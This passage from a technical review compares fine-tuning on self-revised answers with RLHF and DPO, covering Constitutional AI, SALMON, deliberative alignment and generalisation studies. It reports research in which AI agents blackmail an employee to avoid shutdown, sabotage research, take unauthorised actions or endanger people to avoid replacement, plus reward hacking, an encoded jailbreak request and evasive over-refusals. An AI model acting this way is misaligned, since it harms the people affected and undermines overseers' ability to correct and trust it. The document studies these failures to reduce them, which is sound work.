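Training fits the model to this equation by least squares. The model learns to write the preferred answer when its prompt contains the rejected one, and to keep the preferred answer when the prompt already contains it, much as SEFT's reviser learns not to revise a good draft. A second part of the loss trains the model's first answers, favouring those that the reviser would leave unchanged.

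Choi and colleagues argue that SFT is a poor way to train a reviser because the model may learn to predict the target from the user's prompt and ignore the draft. Their loss doesn't fully prevent this, since the preferred answer is the better choice whichever draft the model sees. The stronger evidence that their model uses the draft is that repeated revision helped in practice.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with human-written ones. SRPO's first answers had a win rate 10.5 percentage points above DPO's. After five revisions, SRPO's lead was about 15 points and its win rate was about 90%. A sixth revision did not help further. The models trained with DPO did not improve their summaries by revising them, but they had not been trained to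 revise.

About two-thirds of SRPO's lead over DPO was there before any revision. It may come partly from the method and partly from differences in settings, such as SRPO's learning rate, which was twice DPO's. Choi and colleagues attribute it to SRPO being less sensitive to which answers are in the training pairs.

The SRPO paper uses three artificial answers to show that DPO is sensitive to how often each answer is sampled. The best answer beats the other two in 70% and 75% of comparisons, and the middle one beats the worst in 99%. With equal numbers of each answer in the data, both DPO and SRPO rank the best one first. But when 70% of the sampled answers are the worst one, DPO ranks the middle one first, because it is compared most often with the worst one and almost always wins. SRPO still ranks the best one first.

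The same problem could affect DPO on draft-and-revision pairs. If a model keeps making the same mistake in its drafts, most pairs only show that an answer without that mistake is better. The model may then learn to avoid the mistake without learning which of the remaining answers is best.

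## Does it match RLHF, and what does reinforcement learning add?

In Constitutional AI, SFT on revised answers did not match RLHF. Crowdworkers found SL-CAI less helpful than both RLHF models in the study and ranked its harmlessness between theirs. Training SL-CAI further with reinforcement learning on AI feedback produced RL-CAI, the most harmless of the four models. Two later methods, SALMON and deliberative alignment, also start with SFT on self-generated text and then use reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning itself is harder to isolate, because the second stage usually adds new judgements and more training as well as a new loss.

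### The crowdworker comparison

The four models differed in where they started and whose judgements they learned from:

| Model | Starting point | Source for helpfulness | Source for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful RLHF | Pretrained model | Human comparisons | None |
| HH (helpful and harmless) RLHF | Pretrained model | Human comparisons | Human comparisons |
| SL-CAI | Pretrained model | Answers by a helpful RLHF model | Revisions by a helpful RLHF model |
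| RL-CAI | SL-CAI | Human comparisons | AI comparisons |

Crowdworkers wrote the user's side of each conversation and, at every turn, chose the better of two models' answers. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots of models, which varied in size and stage of training. They converted the results into Elo scores, a chess rating system equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The average snapshot was in only about 680 harmlessness comparisons, so a gap of a few points means little.

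SL-CAI beat the pretrained model on both measures but was less helpful than the helpful RLHF model. This is expected of a model trained by imitation. For ordinary requests, SL-CAI was trained on answers sampled from such a model, so it could at best roughly match that model.

RL-CAI was less harmful than the RLHF models at any given level of helpfulness. All the reinforcement-learning runs used the same prompts, about 1.28 million in total, so the choice of prompts can't explain the difference. The starting models might explain it, because only RL-CAI began from a model already fine-tuned on revised answers.

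Bai and colleagues had earlier stopped using context distillation before RLHF because they saw little benefit from it compared with the improvement from reinforcement learning. This suggests that some kinds of SFT matter little when reinforcement learning follows.

### How the instruction about evasive answers changed the scores

The HH model often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". It probably learned this habit from the comparisons in the team's earlier work, which favoured evasive answers. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the answer that engaged with the question and explained its objections when two answers were equally harmless.

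Workers therefore scored the HH model under a different standard from the one it was trained on. The new instruction probably lowered its harmlessness score and raised that of the helpful RLHF model, which seldom refuses. The gap between their scores was much smaller than in the earlier work, but the instruction may not account for the whole change, because the team had also switched to a different crowdwork company for the tests.

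The HH model's harmlessness score even fell during the later part of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, and a second measure supports this. They trained a language model to predict how successful a crowdworker would feel at getting harmful output, from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 red-team prompts. On this scale, which gives no credit for explaining a refusal, the HH model became steadily less harmful during training. Crowdworkers differ in how they rate their success, but that seems unlikely to produce a steady fall in harmfulness.

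Part of RL-CAI's lead over the HH model therefore comes from its newer labels. A fairer test would have trained the HH model on human comparisons made under the new instruction. Lee and colleagues' later study, in which people and a model labelled the same pairs of answers, is better evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback.

This objection applies less to SL-CAI's result. Revised answers were rarely evasive, so the new instruction should have helped SL-CAI against the HH model, but workers still ranked the HH model as more harmless.

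### From SL-CAI to RL-CAI

Bai and colleagues describe the main purpose of the supervised stage as changing which answers the model tends to give, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, and a model that helps with almost every harmful request gives the reward model few harmless answers to score. After supervised fine-tuning on revised answers, harmless answers are common, and the reward model can pick out the best of them.

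The quality of this starting point seems to matter outside safety too. Zhou and colleagues report that their variant of SFT, which gives less weight to targets to which the model assigns low probability, also improves later reinforcement learning.

In one version of the second stage, RL-CAI, the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing between two answers. It usually stated its choice while reasoning, so the label was close to 0% or 100% even when the answers were similar. Training on these labels produced extreme behaviour, so Bai and colleagues had to limit every label to between 40% and 60%.

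The Bradley–Terry model shows how much this limit does. A reward model that fits a label of 99% exactly gives the preferred answer a lead of $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. For a label of 60%, the lead is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.5$, as in the three-answer example, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred answer against the other by

$$e^{\log 99/0.5} = 99^2 = 9{,}801 \qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{\log 1.5/0.5} = 1.5^2 = 2.25$$

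With the limit in place, the version that reasoned first was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the ordinary one. Too much training could still fill RL-CAI's answers with stock reassurances, an early example of reward hacking.

### Reinforcement learning after principle-driven SFT

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), from the Dromedary team, repeated this sequence without starting from an RLHF model. It applied an improved version of the Dromedary recipe to the pretrained LLaMA-2-70b, using about 150,000 prompts from existing collections, to produce the first version of Dromedary-2.

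For the second stage, they trained a reward model that takes written principles as input along with the answer it scores. The SFT model generated two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts and compared them under each principle. Each training example for the reward model then included a random selection of principles, some of them reversed. Because an example might reward an answer for avoiding the question, the reward model had to use the principles rather than a general idea of quality. When the selected principles led to different preferences, the strongest preference determined the label.

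During PPO, the reward model received three randomly chosen principles for each prompt, so the researchers could change the reward by editing the principles. For example, when the model began to praise its own answers, they added a principle against it. In a test that added self-praise to mislead the reward model, such principles raised its accuracy from 17% to 90%.

LLaMA-2-Chat is a useful comparison because Meta built it from the same pretrained model, using RLHF with over 1.4 million human comparisons:

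| Model | MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70b | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 | 64% |
| Dromedary-2 after SFT | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 | 75% |
| Dromedary-2 after PPO | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 | 84% |

On MT-Bench, SFT on self-generated answers scored the same as RLHF, and further training with PPO then raised Dromedary-2's score above RLHF's. The truthfulness scores show the same pattern, although the LLaMA-2-Chat figure comes from Meta's own evaluation, which may have used a different judge.

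The ranking reverses on AlpacaEval, where LLaMA-2-Chat's answers beat an older OpenAI model's 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for Dromedary-2 after PPO. With 805 prompts, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues left human evaluation for later work. SALMON therefore shows that self-generated SFT can come close to RLHF on some tests, a weaker result than its MT-Bench scores alone suggest.

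The gain from PPO is also hard to interpret. The reward included a bonus for length, and model judges often favour longer answers. The paper lists zero preference annotations for Dromedary-2, but that counts only new annotations. The researchers first trained the reward model on 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic and 160,000 from a Stanford dataset, so the second stage drew on a large amount of human judgement that the first stage didn't use.

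Sun and colleagues also tried the reward model on LLaMA-2-Chat itself. After 100 steps of PPO with only helpfulness principles, its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, which is within the noise for 80 conversations.

### Deliberative alignment

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so developers can train the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series models. The method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related prompt, the developers add the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy to the context, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model, also given the policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and run SFT on both the reasoning and the answer.

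Deliberative alignment is context distillation that keeps the reasoning in the training data. Constitutional AI deletes the critique, whereas deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the policy and work through it. In one published example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

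In the reinforcement-learning stage, the same judge scores the model's new answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) ran ablations, experiments that leave out part of a method to see what it contributes. They found that SFT gives the model a strong initial tendency towards safe reasoning, and that reinforcement learning refines it. Bai and colleagues had described similar roles for the two stages two years earlier.

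OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in almost every way and o1 also has the advantage of reasoning before it answers.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports that by late 2025 most published safety training for reasoning models still relied mainly on SFT, and argues for reinforcement learning instead. It points out that unsafe content can appear in a model's reasoning even when the final answer looks harmless.

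*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to reasoning that the model generates itself, and has the model learn from varied example cases as well as rules. It reports safer answers on three benchmarks of harmful requests and fewer needless refusals. It attributes these gains to varied cases generalising better than a fixed list of rules, so the cases may have contributed as much as reinforcement learning did.

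None of the three main sequences relied on a stronger teacher for its SFT text:

| Method | Who wrote the SFT text | Who judged answers for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A related helpful RLHF model | People for helpfulness, a pretrained model for harmlessness |
| SALMON | The pretrained model, with principles in its prompt | A reward model trained on human comparisons, then on the SFT model's own |
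| Deliberative alignment | The helpful reasoning model, with the policy in its prompt | A judge model that could read the policy |

Smaller models often learn safety reasoning from larger ones instead. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that models trained this way can keep unsafe behaviour from their own base models. The paper's remedy, applied while the model generates answers, still helped after reinforcement learning. This suggests that neither the training on safety reasoning nor the reinforcement learning had fully removed the old behaviour.

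### When judging is easier than writing

Reinforcement learning can do better than direct training on the same comparisons, even with no new human judgement. This is puzzling, because a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any, and the language model's own new answers contain no human preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

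They first prove that the advantage should not exist under ideal conditions, which is consistent with the earlier derivation of DPO from RLHF. The proof assumes that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and that training always finds the best solution. When training uses a reference model, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best policy.

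A second theorem is about SFT. Suppose that each training pair consists of a fixed target answer, which is always the preferred one, and a fresh sample from the model, which is always the rejected one. If the loss is linear in the difference between the two, the push against the samples averages to nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

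Training a model to reject its own samples indiscriminately cancels out on average, leaving only the SFT gradient. Any benefit from rejection therefore has to come from judging which samples are worse. DPO on drafts and revisions avoids this cancellation because its loss isn't linear.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory by training open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

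They used further experiments to test several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training simply takes more steps | Give both versions equal numbers of steps | Online training still won |
| Extra samples make training easier | Nearly triple the number of training prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries | Online training still improved the DPO model |

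The remaining explanation is that a model that judges answers well is simpler than one that writes them well. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. Anyone can judge a finished path by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, while a language model has to choose each word in view of all the ways the summary might continue.

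If simple functions take fewer examples to learn, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good, simple reward model but too small to train a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that reward model, and can ignore policies that no simple reward model would favour. With unlimited comparisons, its advantage over direct training should disappear.

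If this account is right, online training should not help when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training added at most about one percentage point. The other test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. Judging a summary by this score requires the reference text, and with that text, writing a high-scoring summary only requires copying. Online training brought no gain in this test, although another pass of ordinary DPO still helped slightly, so there was room to improve.

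These are good tests because the explanation could easily have failed them. A reward model much smaller than the language model also selected summaries almost as well as one the language model's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. But the evidence comes from one kind of task, and the two-word test also replaced human comparisons with GPT-4o's, so it changed more than the difficulty of writing.

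Swamy and colleagues study two ways of using comparisons and don't test SFT on revised answers, but their account suggests when it should work well. A model judges an answer when it critiques it, then uses that judgment to rewrite the answer. If it can easily repair the faults it finds, SFT on its revisions should capture much of the benefit and leave less for reinforcement learning to add.

The experiments described earlier only partly fit this. Harmful content is relatively easy to remove, yet RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI. Reinforcement learning had other advantages in that experiment, including new comparisons, many more prompts and training that directly discouraged bad answers. SALMON's second stage added human comparisons. Deliberative alignment is closer to a fair test because the same judge filters the SFT data and provides the reward.

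### When a model already produces good answers

Other theoretical work examines what a model can gain from its own judgement alone. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that makes a model favour the answers it already scores highly. Developers can do this each time the model answers, for example by choosing the best of many samples, or they can train the model to give such answers straight away. Training takes more computation at first but saves computation later.

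Sharpening only helps if the model's scores track the quality of its answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* takes the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence that they often do. On this view, a model can have "hidden knowledge", meaning it can recognise a good answer but would need a lot of computation to find one. Similarly, when Swamy and colleagues used a DPO model's implicit reward to select from its own summaries, its win rate rose, though selecting with a separate reward model worked better.

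Whether SFT on selected answers is enough depends on how often the model produces good ones. Suppose an ideal answer has ten features, and each appears independently in 40% of a model's answers. About 1 answer in 10,000 would have all ten. If only perfect answers pass the test, about 0.2% of prompts would have a passing answer among 16 samples, so filtered SFT and reinforcement learning would both have very little to learn from.

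A judge that counts the features is much more useful. Suppose developers choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt, run SFT on them, and then repeat the process with new samples. If the model learns to include each feature as often as the chosen answers do, the results are:

| Stage | Average number of features | Answers with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.0 | 0.01% |
| After one round | 6.7 | 2% |
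| After two rounds | 9.1 | 40% |
| After three rounds | 10.0 | Over 99% |

One round of SFT leaves the model far from ideal because it can only imitate the best answers in the first set of samples. In later rounds, the model can reach answers that it almost never gave before, so repeated SFT here provides exploration, as reinforcement learning does. This depends on sampling again from the improved model and using a score that increases with partial progress.

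Revision can replace much of this search. Suppose a reviser adds each missing feature half the time and never removes one. After four revisions, 68% of answers have all ten features, without anyone scoring or comparing them. One round of SFT on those fourth revisions could teach the model to give such answers directly.

Revision can fix only the problems that the reviser detects. If the reviser never adds one of the ten features, that feature stays in 40% of answers however many revisions the model makes, so at most 40% of answers can be ideal. Reinforcement learning could still raise that share, because the original model includes the feature often enough for a judge to reward it. But if the judge also misses the feature, which is more likely when the same model revises and judges, reinforcement learning won't correct this either.

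## Does training on revised answers carry over to new situations?

Training on revised answers can change a model's behaviour in situations very unlike the training data. In the best-studied case, SFT on advice about other people's ethical dilemmas nearly stopped a model from misbehaving when it faced simulated dilemmas itself. Most of that effect depended on a final rewrite of each answer. The result conflicts with a popular summary of earlier experiments, which says that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises.

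### Tests in which an agent gains by misbehaving

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to correct a failure in the company's own models. The tests put a model in the role of an agent, which acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. In one scenario, the model manages email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown or threaten to reveal the affair. Two other tests offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots.

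*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Its alignment training had been mostly RLHF on ordinary chat, with no tool use, so this is a case of RLHF failing to carry over to a new setting. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

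### The same decision with better reasons

The researchers first trained on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote the scenarios, and a judge model removed any transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's RLHF preference model instead worked even less well.

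The researchers then had the model generate its answers with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told it, for example, to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this prompt before training, as in context distillation. The best version of the prompt reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. Without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but it reasons mostly about its own goals and the rival's faults. With the instructions, an AI tempted to alter performance data reasons that this would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels to a performance measure it considers unfair. Both make the right decision, but the second provides better reasoning to imitate.

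Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They found much the same result when they limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain it. But the instructions may have changed other features of the answers, such as their tone. *Reflect*'s superficial conformity suggested that talking about principles isn't enough by itself, but these tests measure what the model does.

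### The "difficult advice" pipeline

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less informative, because a low misalignment rate may not extend to anything else. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The pipeline has six steps:

1. The developers divide Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
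3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews and rewrites the prompt, for example to make the user sound more like a real person.
5. Claude answers, with a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to follow it as closely as possible.

In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks about a rule that requires human approval for any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of network capacity. Attackers are exploiting the delay this causes, but the rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The answer doesn't give a new threshold. It suggests letting software take small, reversible measures immediately while people approve the more disruptive ones, and includes a question about whether approval could be faster. The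 conversation doesn't involve blackmail or an AI's own survival.

SFT on 3 million tokens of this material matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like data:

| Data for SFT on Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers written under a values instruction | 29 million | 3% |
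| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the final answer rewrite | – | 19% |

The model trained on difficult advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which is stronger evidence of generalisation than the honeypot results alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training on scenarios similar to the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

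### What the final rewrite added

Without the final rewrite, the misalignment rate was almost as high as before training. Kutasov and colleagues describe the rewrite as a 19-fold improvement, but a few extra failures would change that ratio a great deal because the rate with the rewrite was only 1%. The rewrite accounts for about 18 of the 21 percentage points by which training reduced the misalignment rate.

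Constitutional AI left open whether revised answers are better because the model inspects a draft or only because it has read the principles. This experiment offers some evidence that inspection matters. The drafts in step 5 came from a model that already had part of the constitution in its prompt, yet they were poor training data until Claude reread and rewrote them. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the passage used for the rewrite may have been more relevant than the one used for the draft.

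It is unclear why a values instruction was enough for the test-like data but did so little for the advice data. A model trained on scenarios close to the test may be able to directly reuse much of what it learned, including the decision itself. Advice to a grid operator shares only its reasoning with the blackmail test, so the quality of that reasoning may matter more. The instructions in the two experiments also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

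Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised this dataset, and the researchers then fine-tuned the same model on it. This is a clearer case of learning from self-revised data than SEFT, where a larger model did the revising. The researchers say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but they don't give a matched comparison with SFT.

### Already aligned models and a second laboratory

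Anthropic studied models it had already aligned. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted temptation in 78% of runs before the new training, and years of work on Claude's character had shaped both its drafts and its revisions. Extending good behaviour from chat to agents may be much easier than creating it in a model that lacks it. Anthropic also wrote the constitution and designed most of the evaluation.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for failures in new simulated scenarios. Newer Claude models sometimes interfered without permission in research they objected to, although they told the research team. The search gives little evidence of how common such failures are, because it looked for scenarios that produce them, but it shows that models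 with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still take other unauthorised actions.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* provides a partial replication with Gemini 3 Flash. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an answer with a desired trait in its prompt, then refined it in a separate conversation. The training data consisted of single-turn advice, and the researchers chose four tests that differed from it:

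- A simulated therapy client tries to get the model to validate delusions.
- An agent is under pressure to break constraints to meet performance targets.
- An agent faces a conflict of goals or a threat to its autonomy.
- An auditing model spends five turns trying to provoke a violation of a particular trait.

SFT improved the results on all four, with gains that ranged from mild to significant and little sign of lost capability. A stronger model wrote the answers, so this is better evidence for the rewriting procedure than for self-revision.

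The same researchers compared SFT with a bounded form of DPO. They generated the rejected answers without the trait in the prompt, which created the contrast that *Reflect*'s pairs lacked. With good data, changing the loss made little difference in this case. Bounded DPO sometimes did marginally better than SFT, but not consistently, and its settings were harder to tune.

Behaviour can also generalise too far. The researchers generated examples with ambiguous questions to teach the model when to ask for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model began asking for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?". If almost every training example calls for a behaviour, the model can easily reduce its loss by always producing it. The training data also needs examples in which the behaviour would be out of place.

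### After more reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model to see whether such gains last. One had only generic SFT. The other three trained first on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, then on either generic SFT data, high-quality answers about harmlessness, or answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning remained so throughout.

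This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the later rewards favoured the same kind of behaviour. None of the four versions used high-quality answers without the documents, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. For instance, they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

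OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that make aligned choices, and another on documents about AIs that make misaligned ones. It then trained both to reason with SFT and reinforcement learning, without any safety training. The documents affected answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but the models were indistinguishable on average in more realistic agent tasks. Unlike Anthropic's models, these models had seen no demonstrations of how they themselves should behave.

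### Different lessons from the same fine-tuning data

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a model spec, a written description of intended behaviour. They then ran SFT on examples of that behaviour.

The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. The examples favoured cream cheese over Brie, for instance, which could reflect a taste for affordable things or for American ones. One Llama 3.1 8B model was first trained on documents that attributed such preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to support for America. Both models then went through the same SFT on the cheese examples. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

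A rough calculation shows how the starting point can decide the result. Suppose that the affordability documents leave a model with a 9% chance of applying affordability as a general value, a 1% chance of applying pro-American values, and a 90% chance of applying neither. It then sees ten cheese choices. Either value would predict each choice with 90% probability, and a model with neither would make each choice half the time. Bayes' rule gives:

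| General value | After the documents | After ten cheese examples |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 9% | 88% |
| Pro-American | 1% | 10% |
| Neither | 90% | 2% |

The examples make both values much more likely, but they can't change the nine-to-one ratio between them. Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating, but the analogy fits the finding that documents followed by demonstrations worked better than documents alone.

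Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that could leak information or put someone in danger to avoid replacement. The demonstrations were ordinary single-turn conversations. For comparison, they also ran SFT on reasoning and answers without the documents, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment:

| Model | Original misalignment rate | SFT with reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
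|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage shrinks with enough demonstration data. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, SFT alone also brought Qwen3-32B's misalignment close to zero. The documents therefore seem most useful when good demonstrations are scarce. In an online discussion of *Model spec midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the agent experiments started from instruction-tuned models, although the method is meant for base models.

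The content of the spec also mattered. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions improved generalisation. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12%, and explanations to 2%. This agrees with Anthropic's finding about reasons, but the two teams overlap, so it isn't fully independent support.

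### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The case against SFT comes largely from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

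SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used equal computation. The scores under the new rules were:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

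For navigation, the figures are the share of correct steps. SFT clearly did badly here, while reinforcement learning brought modest gains in the card game. Those gains also depended on practice at revising answers. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer, and the model could try again after reading the feedback. In the text version of the card game, ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a single round.

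Reinforcement learning failed without SFT first, because the base model's answers were too disorganised. But after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could no longer restore performance under the new rules.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of SFT's poor generalization to training prompts that never changed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands as numbers.

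The researchers then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the old commands as correct, and the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that had always been the same. Training with random words for the commands largely fixed this.

Varied prompts did not solve everything, however. They hardly helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, which introduces numbers above 10. That required training on worked reasoning as well as answers:

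| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Card game, face cards as 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69% | 10% | 80% |

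SFT with both improvements beat reinforcement learning on all three variations. But the worked reasoning came from the correct answers of another Qwen model, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. SFT was therefore passing on skills that the other model had learned through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning baseline may also have been weak, since the Llama version solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

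Testing a model after only brief training can also understate how well the training carries over. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its gains outside mathematics were small, and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44% to 63%. Training on lower-quality solutions instead reduced the score from 44% to 38%, while training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised it to 53%. Smaller models trained on the same data often learned to write at length without reasoning better.

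Good generalisation in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another. The same training also made the models less safe. Their reasoning justified answering harmful requests, for example on the grounds that the purpose was educational. The drop in safety was much larger when the training data included reasoning. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the problem-solving patterns in the worked solutions, since the mathematics itself was harmless.

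### Whether the loss or the data decides

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning and SFT more evenly by matching the amount of data. Their reinforcement learning used eight sampled answers per problem, whereas SFT in such comparisons often uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

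SFT generalised less well than reinforcement learning when it was trained on one answer per problem. Training it on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning used, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Training it on as many answers as reinforcement learning sampled in total, about 138,000, closed all of it, even though most of the extra answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its training answers came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

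Part of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. After SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Guessing would score about 10%, so the low score suggests a problem with the format of the answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and this difference alone adds almost four points to the gap between the two models' averages over twelve tasks.

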